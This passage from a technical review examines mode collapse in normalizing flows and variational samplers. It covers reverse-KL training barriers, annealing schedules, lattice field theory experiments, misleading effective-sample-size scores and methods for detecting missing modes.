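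Larger batches would not solve the problem, because a collapsed model can be a true local minimum. This can happen even in a model with one adjustable parameter, such as an equal mixture of two Gaussians of variance 1, one with its mean fixed at 4 and the other with an adjustable mean $m$. This model matches the target exactly when $m = -4$.

| Position $m$ of the movable Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
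|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 2.42 | 4.0 |
| −2 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |

If both Gaussians start at 4, reverse KL has to rise from 0.69 to about 2.4 before it can fall to 0 as the movable Gaussian moves toward the missing mode, so gradient descent leaves that Gaussian where it is, even with exact gradients. Forward KL falls steadily from 15.3 to 0 along the same path, so gradient descent moves the Gaussian to the missing mode. The model can match the target perfectly, so limited expressivity does not explain the failure under reverse KL.

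The barrier exists because the model has to move its probability across the valley. Soletskyi and colleagues point out that reverse KL is a convex function of the model's distribution. Training would therefore face no local minima if it could transfer probability directly from one mode to the other. For example, if the two Gaussians stay at −4 and 4 and only their weights change, reverse KL falls steadily from 0.69 to 0 as the weights become equal. But a flow changes its distribution by moving points continuously. Hertrich and Gruhlke note that reverse KL is not convex along such paths unless the target is log-concave, which a target with several modes never is.

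Hertrich and Gruhlke observe that continuous flows can avoid this collapse when training also penalises the squared velocity of the flow. The penalty limits how far the samples travel, and if it is strong enough the combined objective is convex. In the running example, with their objective

$$\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\,W_2^2(q, q_{\text{old}}) + \mathrm{KL}(q,p),$$

where $W_2$ is a distance that measures how far probability has to move, this happens when $\tau$ is below 1/15. One such step does not reach the target, so they chain many steps and train a new flow for each. This supports the training explanation, but not cleanly, since a chain of flows can also be much steeper than a single one.

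### Collapse in a model that contains the target

Soletskyi and colleagues ruled out limited expressivity by choosing a model that can match its target exactly for some setting of its parameters. The target is a mixture of two Gaussians with identity covariance, means $\mu_\star$ and $-\mu_\star$, and unequal weights $w_\star$ and $1 - w_\star$. The model is also a mixture of two such Gaussians. The modes are $2R$ apart, where $R$ is the length of $\mu_\star$.

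In their simplest case, the model has the correct weights from the start and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of the correct length $R$. Training only has to find their directions. Three numbers then describe the whole process, whatever the dimension: $m_1$ and $m_2$, the cosines of the angles that the model's means make with $\mu_\star$, and $s$, the cosine of the angle between the model's means. The first of these changes according to

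$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = w_1\,a(m_1)\,(1-m_1^2) + (s\,m_1 - m_2)\,f(s),$$

where $w_1$ is the weight of the first Gaussian, and $m_2$ obeys the same equation with the indices exchanged. The term with $f$ comes from the model's entropy and pushes its two Gaussians apart. The term with $a$ pulls each of them towards a target mode.

When the modes are far apart, $f$ becomes exponentially small. Each Gaussian then moves independently, and nothing prevents both from going to the same mode, which Soletskyi and colleagues call mean alignment. They found a critical value of $R$ below which the collapsed states are unstable and training never ends in them. Above it, a stable collapsed state appears in which $s$ is positive, so the model's means point in similar directions. The starting directions then determine whether training ends in the correct solution, the collapsed one, or a third with a Gaussian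 on each mode but the weights exchanged.

A different mechanism appears when the weights are trainable too. Early in training, both Gaussians move towards the same target mode. Once one reaches it, the other's weight starts to shrink. The gradient for that Gaussian's mean is proportional to its weight, so it moves more and more slowly. With $R = 1.9$, it eventually reached the other mode and regained its weight, but with $R = 2.5$ it never did. Even where recovery is possible, Soletskyi and colleagues estimate that it takes a time proportional to $e^{R^2}$, so a run that stops too early looks the same as permanent collapse. Going from $R = 3$ to $R = 4$ would make recovery take about 1,100 times as long.

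Small changes to the algorithm also affect how often weights vanish. The weights must add up to 1, and Soletskyi and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing this with the same model, target and objective. Weights vanished more often when they were corrected after every step than when the parametrisation guaranteed the correct sum.

None of this involves a steep map, so it shows that training alone can lose a mode. It is harder to establish whether training also loses modes in flows. In the plane, a RealNVP flow covered two modes with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 when they were 5 apart. When they were 6.2 apart, two clumps began to form but only one survived. The wider separation made the optimisation harder, but it also raised the steepness of an exact map from about 22 to about 119, so a threshold in the separation is compatible with either explanation.

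Two other results from the same flow experiments distinguish the two explanations better. The first is that the critical separation fell as the number of dimensions rose, for the flows as well as for the Gaussian mixtures. The steepness of an exact map does not explain this on its own, because for two Gaussians a fixed distance apart it is the same in any number of dimensions. The training explanation does, because random starting directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to $\mu_\star$, with cosines of around $1/\sqrt d$, so small differences in the weights of the target modes are enough to pull both of the model's Gaussians the same way. The evidence is not conclusive for flows, because a steep map may also be harder for a network to learn when there are more coordinates.

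For the second result, Soletskyi and colleagues replaced the standard Gaussian base with a mixture of two Gaussians that had the target's weights and separation but pointed in a random direction. A rotation, which has steepness 1, turns this base exactly into the target. Some runs still collapsed, and steepness cannot be the reason, although the flow did have to learn the rotation. Other runs, from different random starts, kept both modes at every separation tried, in up to 128 dimensions, whereas flows with a standard Gaussian base collapsed beyond a certain separation. So the two-mode base helped a good deal. Both explanations would predict this, because the base removes the need for a steep map and also starts the model with two separate clumps.

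### Annealing changes the path and keeps the model

Annealing first trains the model on a flattened version of the target, with density proportional to $p^\beta$ for some $\beta < 1$, and then gradually raises $\beta$ to 1. At a high temperature, defined as $1/\beta$ by analogy with physics, the modes are so wide that they overlap. Annealing leaves the model and the final target unchanged, so the model must already have been able to represent any mode that annealing recovers.

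*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié, 2026) works out how likely this is to succeed. It shares two authors with the earlier study and uses a similar setting. The target and the model each consist of two Gaussians, but the model now has trainable variances and both its weights are fixed at ½. In the main example, the target has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, $R = 3$, and 512 dimensions.

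Ordinary training collapsed, and so did training from a very wide start, in which the model's Gaussians covered both modes. Their variances shrank to 1 before their means had separated, and both ended up on the same mode. Covering every mode at the start is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. When the temperature started at 90 and fell gradually, the variances stayed close to it, and each Gaussian settled on a different mode.

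The analysis divides training into a hot phase and a cold phase. In the hot phase, the entropy term dominates and pushes the model's two means to opposite sides of the origin. The difference between $m_1$ and $m_2$ then grows exponentially. In the cold phase, the Gaussians ignore each other. Each goes to the heavier mode if its cosine is above $-\varepsilon$ and to the lighter one otherwise, where

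$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2R^2}\ln\frac{w_\star}{1-w_\star}.$$

In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.077, while the starting cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.044. Without a hot phase, both Gaussians start on the heavier mode's side in 92% of runs. With one, both modes survive if the difference between the cosines has grown beyond $2\varepsilon$ by the time the cold phase begins. Fogliani and colleagues write the probability of collapse as an integral over a Gaussian, which simplifies to

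$$P(\text{collapse}) = \operatorname{erf}\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt d\; e^{-I}\big), \qquad I = \int_0^{t_1}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\kappa)\,\beta(t)\,R^2}{2\pi}}\;dt .$$

Here $\operatorname{erf}$ is the error function, $t_1$ is the time at which the cold phase begins and $\kappa$ is the rate at which $\ln\beta$ rises. If $\beta$ rises exponentially from $\beta_i$ to 1 over a time $t_0$, then $\kappa = \ln(1/\beta_i)/t_0$ and

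$$I = \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\sqrt{1-\kappa}}{\kappa}\,\big(\sqrt\alpha - R\sqrt{\beta_i}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ fixes the switch between the phases at $\beta = \alpha/R^2$. For their example, with $\alpha = 0.85$, the formula gives:

| Starting temperature | Annealing time $t_0$ | Probability of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 73% |
| 90 | 25 | 17% |
| 90 | 50 | 1% |
| 18 | 25 | 46% |
| 9,000 | 25 | 40% |

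Slower annealing always helps, but a higher starting temperature helps only up to a point. If training starts too cool, the hot phase is too short for the means to separate. If it starts too hot, the means hardly separate at first, because the speed of separation is proportional to $R\sqrt\beta$. The temperature also has to fall faster to reach 1 in the same time. It therefore helps to raise the annealing time together with the starting temperature.

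The formula is an approximation that assumes many dimensions, a rate $\kappa$ below 1, and an abrupt switch between the phases, whereas the real transition is smooth. Fogliani and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.85$ to fit their simulations, so part of the agreement comes from the fit. But this single value reproduces the collapse rates well over a wide range of annealing times and starting temperatures. The agreement is worst when the starting temperature is already close to the switch.

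They repeated the experiment with eight-layer RealNVP flows in 128 dimensions, using the same two modes and 200 runs for each schedule. Without annealing, or with too low a starting temperature, the flows always collapsed. With a suitable schedule, the flows usually kept both modes, and for a fixed annealing time there was again a best starting temperature. The same pattern appeared with five modes about 6 apart, where one mode held half of the probability and the others held an eighth each.

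A run counted as collapsed if the spread of its samples along the line through the modes was below 1.6. Fogliani and colleagues call this spread a variance, but the 2.6 they give for a correct model is the target's standard deviation. If they used the variance, a run counted as collapsed when the smaller mode held less than about 2% of the probability, and if they used the standard deviation, less than about 5%. The smaller mode holds 20% in the target, so a run could pass this test with quite wrong weights.

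An exact map for this two-mode target needs a steepness of about 81, which eight affine layers can easily reach. The annealed runs recovered both modes, which confirms that the flow could represent them, so the runs without annealing failed for another reason. Steepness may still have affected training. A flattened target needs a much gentler map, so annealing also gives the flow time to become steep while it can still reach both modes. Steepness cannot explain why annealing helped the Gaussian mixtures in the same way, since they contain no map.

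### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test has to vary the steepness cap and the starting point independently. One could use a residual flow, whose cap the designer sets, and a target made of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 14.2 apart. For this target, the caps of 10 and 100 fall on either side of the switch calculated above. One would train each flow with reverse KL twice, once from the usual starting point near the identity and once from a starting point that already covers both modes. Training with forward KL would produce the second starting point, since this target is easy to sample.

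| Cap | Usual start | Start that covers both modes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both explanations predict collapse | Both predict collapse |
| 100 | Expressivity predicts two modes, training predicts collapse | Both predict two modes |

The decisive case is a cap of 100 with the usual start. The covering start serves as a control. If the flow keeps both modes from there, with a reverse KL below 0.69, then it can represent them well enough to score better on the objective than a collapsed flow, and a collapse from the usual start is a failure of training. The experimenter would also have to measure how steep the trained maps become, since this can be far below the cap, and repeat each case with many random seeds.

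The RealNVP runs of Fogliani and colleagues come close to this test for modes about 6 standard deviations apart, and they suggest that training is the cause. For the target of Tam and colleagues, whose modes are 31 standard deviations apart, the cause is unresolved. The missing control is to start their four-layer flow, in the original coordinates, from a state that covers both modes and see whether reverse KL training keeps them. If forward KL training cannot produce such a state, that would be evidence that the flow is too limited, although the forward KL training itself could also have failed.

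## How often do flows trained on an energy function miss modes?

In published experiments, the share of training runs that lose a mode ranges from none to all, depending on the target and the training method. Nobody appears to have surveyed how often it happens in practice. Researchers chose most of the test targets because they are hard or because the right answer is known, and they usually trained each flow one to four times. The results are therefore better evidence of when flows lose modes than of how common the loss is.

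The energy function represents different things in different fields. The energy of a molecule determines the probability of each of its shapes at a given temperature. In lattice field theory, physicists replace space and time with a grid that has a number at every site, and a formula called the action serves as the energy. In Bayesian statistics, the energy is minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood. Conventional simulations can get stuck in one mode, whereas a trained flow draws every sample independently and has no barrier to cross. But *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) points out that this only moves the difficulty from sampling to training.

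Because a flow has an exact density, its user can correct many of its errors afterwards, usually by applying the importance weights $w(x)$ when computing averages. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal distributions in lattice field theory* (Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) also uses flow samples as proposals in a Markov chain, which accepts a new sample with probability $\min(1, w(\text{new})/w(\text{old}))$. Both methods can correct bridges between modes and wrong relative weights, but they can't add a mode that the flow never produces.

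A rare sample from the missing mode even harms the Markov chain. In the running example, the modes are at −4 and 4. If a flow that reproduces only the mode at 4 ever proposes −4, the chain accepts it. The chain then accepts each ordinary proposal, near 4, with a probability of about $10^{-14}$, so in practice it never leaves −4.

### A perfect score for half the target

Nearly every sample from the one-mode flow has a weight of ½, so the flow's effective sample size (ESS) is 1. The average weight, which is the usual estimate of the normalising constant $Z$, gives $Z/2$ here. In theory, enough samples would correct this estimate, because the flow's density is not exactly zero on the left. But the missing half of the average comes from samples near −4, and only about one draw in $10^{15}$ falls below −4.

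Xu proves that this is a general weakness. If the flow's log density is within $\delta$ of the correct one on the modes it covers, and it produces nothing elsewhere, then

$$\mathrm{ESS} \ge e^{-4\delta},$$

however much of the target is missing. With $\delta = 0.05$, the ESS is at least 0.82. The same thing happened with trained flows. On a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions, RealNVP flows trained with reverse KL reached only two modes and missed 78–87% of the probability, yet had an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97. Feng and colleagues call such a score a "fake ESS".

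Xu shows that the expected value of the estimate of $Z$ is $Z$ times the share of the target in the modes that the flow reaches, so anyone who knew $Z$ could calculate the missing share. But $Z$ is unknown in these problems. Comparing the estimate with $Z$ also doesn't detect wrong weights on the modes. In one of Xu's tests, a sampler reached all 32 modes but put 64% of the probability in the wrong ones. Its estimate of $Z$ was within 1% of the truth, while its ESS fell to 0.14.

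Training losses are no more reliable as a warning of missed modes. The evidence lower bound (ELBO), the usual measure of progress in this kind of training, equals $\log Z$ minus the reverse KL. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of 40 equally likely Gaussians whose $\log Z$ is 0. In 50 dimensions, its ELBO was −3.690, almost exactly $-\ln 40$, the value for a perfect fit to one of the 40 modes. Its ESS was 0.997, far higher than the 0.077 in two dimensions, where the same kind of model had spread over several modes.

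### One flow, five training losses

Feng and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison. On each target, they trained the same spline flow from the same starting point with several losses, using only the energy function and its gradient.

- **Forward KL.** This loss needs samples from the target, and there are none, so the algorithm makes substitutes at every training step. It draws a batch from the flow, resamples it according to the importance weights, and moves each copy by a short random walk that tends to go downhill in energy. For some targets it does this in several smaller rounds.
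- **KL + target variation.** This adds a penalty on the log-ratio $\log(p/q)$ when it differs between the substitute samples.
- **KL + search.** This also applies the penalty at points from a separate search for modes. The search scatters samples from the base distribution with wide noise, follows the energy downhill from each one to a minimum, and finishes with a short random walk.
- **KLXX.** This is the method that the paper proposes. It applies the second penalty to an equal mixture of search points and the flow's own samples.
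- **FAB.** This earlier method trains on samples drawn mostly from regions that the flow underweights.

The first of these is called forward KL, but it lacks the usual protection against missing modes. Every substitute sample derives from a sample of the flow, so the substitutes also miss any mode that the flow has lost, unless a short random walk happens to reach it.

The penalty in the next three losses is the log-ratio variation,

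$$X_\omega = \mathbb E_{x,x'\sim\omega}\left|\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \log\frac{p(x')}{q(x')}\right|,$$

where $\omega$ is the distribution of the points at which the loss compares $p$ and $q$. It is zero when the ratio is the same at all these points, and the unknown constant in $p$ cancels. The search finds modes in the wrong proportions, because a mode with a wide basin attracts more points whatever its probability. That does no harm here, since the penalty asks only for a constant ratio. KLXX adds the flow's own samples because the search points all lie inside modes and so give no information about bridges. The ratio is very high in a missing mode and very low in a bridge, so it can be constant over both sets of points only if the flow covers the modes and leaves the gaps nearly empty.

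Four of the targets are two-dimensional. The table gives the ESS, with coverage in brackets. To measure coverage, Feng and colleagues ran the search again to make an independent reference set. Around each reference point, they drew a ball extending to the point's fifth-nearest neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain a sample from the flow.

| Target | Forward KL | KL + target variation | KL + search | KLXX | FAB, no buffer |
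|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moon | 0.884 (1.000) | 0.894 (1.000) | 0.849 (1.000) | 0.931 (1.000) | 0.906 (1.000) |
| Three-Well | 0.977 (0.760) | 0.991 (0.760) | 0.968 (0.970) | 0.989 (0.977) | 0.988 (0.962) |
| Himmelblau | 0.978 (0.516) | 0.978 (0.516) | 0.949 (1.000) | 0.979 (1.000) | 0.984 (0.516) |
| Sparse | 0.914 (0.534) | 0.896 (0.233) | 0.892 (1.000) | 0.916 (1.000) | 0.982 (0.534) |

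On Himmelblau, a landscape with four wells, the flow covered two wells when trained with forward KL and all four when trained with KLXX. The effective sample size (ESS) was nearly the same in both cases, 0.978 and 0.979, so it could not be used to detect the missing wells. On Sparse, a mixture of four narrow Gaussians, adding the target variation made the result worse, and the flow covered only one mode.

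The reference points are not in the target's proportions, so coverage does not measure a share of the target's probability. Coverage also leaves out any mode that the search never finds, which matters more for targets whose modes are unknown in advance. Each entry comes from one training run, so the table does not give a collapse rate.

Feng and colleagues note that the missing modes in the FAB column may be due only to their version of the method. They ran it without the original's buffer of past samples, which is there partly to reduce noise in the gradients.

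### Eighteen collapses out of eighteen

The lattice experiment has three runs for each setting. The target is a field on a square grid of 6×6 or 8×8 sites, in a model known as $\phi^4$ theory. Neighbouring sites tend to agree, so the field is mostly positive or mostly negative, and a small tilt makes the positive state the rarer one. For reference, Feng and colleagues used parallel tempering, which runs copies of a simulation at several temperatures and exchanges them. It gave the positive well a probability of 0.1256 on the small grid and 0.1265 on the large one. The flows' estimates, after reweighting, were:

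| Loss | 6×6: ESS | 6×6: positive well | 8×8: ESS | 8×8: positive well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.84–0.87 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.74–0.77 | 0, 0, 0 |
| KL + target variation | 0.97–0.98 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.91–0.92 | 0, 0, 0 |
| FAB, no buffer | 0.93 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.87–0.88 | 0, 1, 0 |
| KL + search | 0.94–0.95 | 0.127, 0.126, 0.127 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.126, 0.127, 0.124 |
| KLXX | 0.95–0.96 | 0.128, 0.127, 0.127 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.132, 0.129, 0.131 |

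Flows trained with the three losses that don't search for modes collapsed in all 18 runs. In three of those runs, the flow kept only the rarer well and lost 87% of the target. Flows trained with the two losses that do search covered both wells in all 12 runs. At both sizes, the highest ESS came from a loss that led to collapse every time, so selecting a model by ESS would have meant choosing a collapsed one.

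The same flow kept both wells under two of the five losses, so it could represent both, and the 18 failures came from the training. This supports the training explanation for these targets. The immediate cause was that the training samples stopped containing the second well, which is slightly different from the vanishing gradient of reverse KL.

### Ninety-six runs without a missing mode

On another target, the same kind of flow never lost a mode. Its energy is

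$$U(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2 + 12\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-x_i^2},$$

so each of the first $k$ coordinates has two equally likely wells, at about −1.78 and 1.78, and the others are ordinary Gaussians. Feng and colleagues tried 16 dimensions from 16 to 256, with $k$ rising from 4 to 8, which gives between 16 and 256 modes. They compared six methods, the five above and a loss similar to KL + target variation. In all 96 combinations of method and dimension, every mode appeared among 80,000 fresh samples.

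This test shows only whether a mode appears in the samples, not whether it has the right weight. With 256 modes, each should receive about 312 of the samples, so a mode with a hundredth of its proper weight would still appear at least once 96% of the time. Each combination was also run only once. Even so, the results differ sharply from those on the lattice, which narrows down what makes a target hard.

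The steepness of the map does not explain this. By the isoperimetric bound, an exact map for this target needs a Lipschitz constant of about 17,000, almost six times that of the running example. The flows matched the target only approximately, but closely enough to keep every mode.

A large number of dimensions or modes is not enough to cause collapse either. The flows kept 256 modes in 256 dimensions but lost two of four modes in two dimensions.

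The position of the modes relative to the starting distribution seems to matter more. In the product target, a Gaussian centred at zero starts with half its samples on each side of every barrier, and the wells are less than two standard deviations away. On Himmelblau, the wells are 3.6 to 5.0 from the centre of a standard Gaussian, and only about 0.15% of the starting samples lie that far out. On Two-Moon, both crescents are close to the starting distribution, and no method missed a mode.

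The barriers also differ in kind. In the product target, a sample can move between neighbouring modes by changing one coordinate, and the barrier height is 9.9 in any dimension. On the lattice, the whole field has to change sign, which would raise the energy by about 46 on the small grid and 82 on the large one if all the sites moved together. A boundary sweeping across the grid needs less energy, but it still involves many sites at once. A short random walk has practically no chance of crossing such a barrier, so once the flow's samples have drifted into one well, nothing brings them back to the other.

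The effect of symmetry is harder to judge. The product target's modes are mirror images with equal weights, while the tilt on the lattice favours one well, which could give the drift a direction. But older experiments found collapse on lattices without a tilt, so collapse does not require unequal weights.

For harder targets, Feng and colleagues trained a chain of flows, each covering a small step from the starting distribution towards the target, with reweighting and random walks in between. With this arrangement, even KL + target variation kept all six modes of a model of interacting clock hands on an 8×8 grid. Both it and KLXX also populated every well that a reference simulation found for one bond rotation in each of three molecules with 12 to 18 atoms. On the largest molecule, though, the algorithm discarded the trained flow in the last five stages of both runs because leaving the samples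 where they were gave a higher ESS, so those stages relied on reweighting and random walks alone.

There is less evidence from larger molecules. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schopmans and Friederich in which FAB only partly resolved the stable states of the largest molecule tested.

### Earlier evidence from lattice fields

Hackett and colleagues had already seen how the outcome changes as two modes move apart. They trained a 24-layer RealNVP flow with reverse KL on a 10×10 lattice and varied a parameter $m^2$ that controls the separation. The cases below had no tilt, so both modes were equally likely.

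| $m^2$ | Modes | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| −3.6 | Overlap substantially | The flow started heavily biased towards one mode and gradually balanced the two |
| −4 | Borderline | The flow covered one mode for about 22,000 steps, then suddenly covered both |
| −5 | Well separated | The flow collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed to the end of a long run |

The borderline run, which used strong gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update), would have looked permanently collapsed if it had stopped early. Without clipping, the flow switched between one mode and two before settling on two after 100,000 to 150,000 steps. At $m^2 = -5$, the collapsed flow had a high ESS. Hackett and colleagues conclude that samples from the model alone cannot reveal a missed mode when $Z$ is unknown.

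When Hackett and colleagues added a tilt at $m^2 = -4$, the flow first collapsed onto the less likely mode in at least half of the runs, so a collapsed flow may not keep the most likely mode. They suspect that their architecture favours positive fields. They did not systematically study how the results depend on the random seed, so their work gives no collapse rates either.

Nicoli and colleagues turned the missing probability into a number. Call the flow's effective support the region where $q$ is larger than some tiny fraction of $p$. They estimate the share $\bar w$ of the target's probability that lies in this region by

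$$\bar w \approx \left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{e^{-U(x_i)}}{q(x_i)}\right)\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \frac{q(y_j)}{e^{-U(y_j)}}\right),$$

where the $x_i$ come from the flow and the $y_j$ from the target. The first factor estimates $Z$ times the covered share. The second estimates $1/Z$. For the flow with only one of two equal modes, the factors are $Z/2$ and $1/Z$, and $\bar w$ is ½.

The same number limits the error of any average computed with the flow. If a quantity $O$ never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, then

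$$|\bar O - O^*| \le B\,(1-\bar w),$$

where $O^*$ is the true average and $\bar O$ is the reweighted one. (The formula as printed has $\bar w$ in place of $1-\bar w$, but the definitions imply the version here.) In the running example, let $O$ be 1 on the right of zero and −1 on the left. The true average is 0, the one-mode flow gives ½, and the bound is also ½. A user who does not know $Z$ has to divide by the sum of the weights instead, and then gets 1, an error twice as large. For quantities without a maximum, Nicoli and colleagues divide the target into layers by energy. They multiply the missing probability in each layer by the largest value of the quantity there, and add up the results.

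The experiments used a lattice without a tilt. On a 16×8 grid, a reverse KL flow dropped one of the two modes, with $\bar w$ around 0.5 over a wide range of the coupling between neighbours. Building the mirror symmetry into the flow solved this on the small grid. On a 64×8 grid, the symmetric flow also failed once the modes were far apart, but it had hardly any overlap with the target, so Nicoli and colleagues do not count this as mode collapse in the strict sense. A flow trained on 50 million samples from a conventional simulation avoided both problems on both grids.

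Computing $\bar w$ requires samples from the target, but Nicoli and colleagues use the flow to estimate the free energy $F = -T\ln Z$ with fewer simulations. A conventional calculation needs simulations at a series of parameter values leading to the one of interest, while a calculation with a flow needs only one simulation, at that value. The two factors of $\bar w$ then give two estimates of $F$, one too high if the flow misses part of the target and one too low if the flow puts probability where the target has almost none. The true value lies between them, so a gap between the estimates is a warning that the flow has one or both of these faults.

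### Forty modes in fifty dimensions

The largest comparison of methods is the benchmark by Blessing and colleagues. To measure collapse, they introduced entropic mode coverage. For a target with $M$ equally likely modes, let $q_j$ be the share of the model's samples in mode $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{EMC} = -\sum_{j=1}^M q_j \log_M q_j .$$

The score is 1 when all modes receive equal shares and 0 when one mode receives everything. (The printed formula averages an entropy over single samples, which would give 0 whenever each sample clearly belongs to one mode. The reported values fit the version here.) Because of the logarithm, the score can stay high even when many modes are missing. A model that covers only 20 of 40 modes, equally, still scores 0.81. Raising $M$ to the power of the score gives the number of equally likely modes that would have the same entropy, here 20, which is more intuitive.

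The benchmark includes code for plain flows trained with reverse KL but reports few or none of their results, so the evidence on flows comes from three hybrid methods. FAB starts its annealing from a RealNVP flow. The other two, AFT and CRAFT, move a population of samples through a series of gradually sharper targets, using a simple flow for each step and resampling along the way.

All three methods reached every mode on two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians and of Student-t distributions. In 50 and 200 dimensions, all three collapsed, as did every other method in the benchmark except those based on diffusion. On the product target, 256 dimensions did no harm, but that target has a convenient layout that a mixture lacks, since a centred starting distribution already has samples on both sides of every barrier.

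Blessing and colleagues also identify resampling as a cause. When the importance weights are very uneven, resampling replaces most of the population with copies of a few samples, and any mode without a heavily weighted sample disappears. Leaving resampling out of a conventional annealing method without flows reduced the collapse but worsened the ELBO. Feng and colleagues also resampled the substitute samples they used for forward KL, so the same effect may have contributed to the collapses in their lattice experiments.

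Two further targets have ten classes of images as their modes:

| Method | Handwritten digits: EMC | Equivalent modes | Fashion items: EMC | Equivalent modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.915 | 8.2 | 0.349 | 2.2 |
| CRAFT | 0.772 | 5.9 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| AFT | 0.727 | 5.3 | 0.011 | 1.0 |

These densities come from a trained additive coupling flow, so a flow can represent them. That makes limited expressivity a less likely reason for FAB's losses, though FAB's own flow may have been smaller. An additive flow has only as many density peaks as its base, so the ten classes must be clumps of probability joined by thin, dense ridges rather than modes in the strict sense.

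Blessing and colleagues trained each model with four random seeds and recorded the coverage at the point in training with the highest ELBO. A user without samples from the target would choose the same point. But the ELBO hardly penalises a lost mode, so the model may be more collapsed at that point than at others in the same run.

### Detecting a missing mode without reference samples

The measures from Blessing and colleagues and from Nicoli and colleagues require known modes or samples from the target. In September 2026, Xu proposed a check that requires only the energy function and its first two derivatives. It relies on the observation that finding one point in a missing mode is much easier than training a model to sample from that mode.

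1. Start an optimiser from many widely scattered points and collect the density peaks that it reaches.
2. Estimate the probability of each mode by fitting a Gaussian to its peak. If $A_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at peak $x_j$, the mode's unnormalised probability is roughly $m_j = e^{-U(x_j)}(2\pi)^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det A_j}$. Dividing by the sum over all modes gives $p_j$.
3. Draw samples from the model, assign each to the nearest mode, and let $q_j$ be the share in mode $j$.
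4. Add up the shortfalls of $q_j$ below $p_j$ to get $M$, the total missing probability.

The Gaussian fit can be crude because only the ratios between modes matter. If it overestimates every mode by the same factor, the factor cancels.

Xu tested the check on three targets in 16 dimensions with 8 or 32 modes, for which the exact answer is known. The check took 2.7% as much computation as training the sampler, and its average error in $M$ was 0.018 on a mixture of Gaussians and about 0.001 on the other two targets. The main alternative, comparing normalising constants with a carefully tuned annealing method, took between 70% and 280% as much computation as the training. Its errors were 0.015 on the mixture, and 0.008 and 0.111 on the others. The check's advantage shrinks as the dimension grows, because the matrix of second derivatives takes more computation. Xu estimates that the check would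 take as long as the training at about 700 dimensions.

The check can itself miss modes, so Xu added a warning that compares the results with those from a quarter as many starting points. It accepts the answer only if the number of modes and their total probability have almost stopped growing, and if hardly any of that probability is in modes that only one starting point reached. It accepted 16 of 60 test configurations, and 15 of these had an error below 0.01. In the other one, both searches found the same four of the eight modes, and the estimate was wrong by 0.29. A search with 1,024 starting points has a 36% chance of missing a mode that attracts one starting point in a thousand, even if that mode holds most of the target's probability.

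No refinement will remove this weakness entirely. Xu proves that for any finite number of evaluations at finite precision, two targets can give the same measured values at every evaluated point yet differ in missing probability by almost 1. The proof places an extra mode so far from those points that it changes the measured values by less than the measurement precision. A check of this kind can find missing modes, but passing it doesn't prove that there are none.

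The method was also of limited use on a realistic system, a cluster of 13 atoms whose energy has about 1,500 local minima. At low temperature, one minimum held all the probability, so there were no other modes to miss. At higher temperatures, several minima shared the probability, but a search from 500 starting points found only 3–4% of the probability that a search from 6,000 found. At an intermediate temperature, the smaller search found 63% on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between repetitions. Xu found no temperature at which the cluster had several important modes and the check was reliable.

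## How often do models trained on data miss modes?

In the few tests where researchers knew the modes in advance, flows trained by maximum likelihood have kept all of them, though some left bridges of probability between modes or got the weights slightly wrong. Older GANs, whose generators don't need to be invertible, lost far more modes. There is no general rate for large image models because nobody knows how many modes their data has.

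### Likelihood-trained flows on problems with known answers

Forward KL, which maximum likelihood minimises, barely changes when a model loses a rare mode. Suppose a mode holds 0.1% of the data and the model gives it a hundredth of that. The forward KL is 0.0036 nats (natural-logarithm units) per sample. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, that is less than 0.000002 bits per dimension, too small to show in test scores, which papers usually quote to two decimal places. A useful test of coverage therefore needs a target distribution whose modes are known.

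*Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* first fits RealNVP flows to mixtures of one, two and three Gaussians in the plane. The training points are spread uniformly over a square 24 units wide, and the loss weights each point by its likelihood, which gives an estimate of forward KL. This setting favours mode coverage because the uniform points reach every mode, which an ordinary dataset may not.

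| Modes in the target | Forward KL | Wasserstein distance | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.135 | 0.085 |

The Wasserstein distance here is the average of the distances along each coordinate. The noise floor is this distance between two halves of a sample from the target, which is about what a perfect model would score.

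The flows found every mode, and so did another flow on three modes in three dimensions. The thin bridges described earlier are visible in plots of the samples but hardly raise forward KL.

The paper describes both multimodal distances as clearly above the noise floor. For two modes, the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the distance exceeds the floor by only 14%. The floor is uncertain by more than that, since a second estimate for the three-mode target was 0.107 instead of 0.085. The two-mode distance could also come from wrong mode weights rather than bridges. The modes are 12 apart along one axis, so moving 2% of the probability from one to the other produces a distance of 0.24 along that axis, or 0.12 averaged over both coordinates, which is as much as the whole measured distance. The plots are better evidence of bridges than the distances are.

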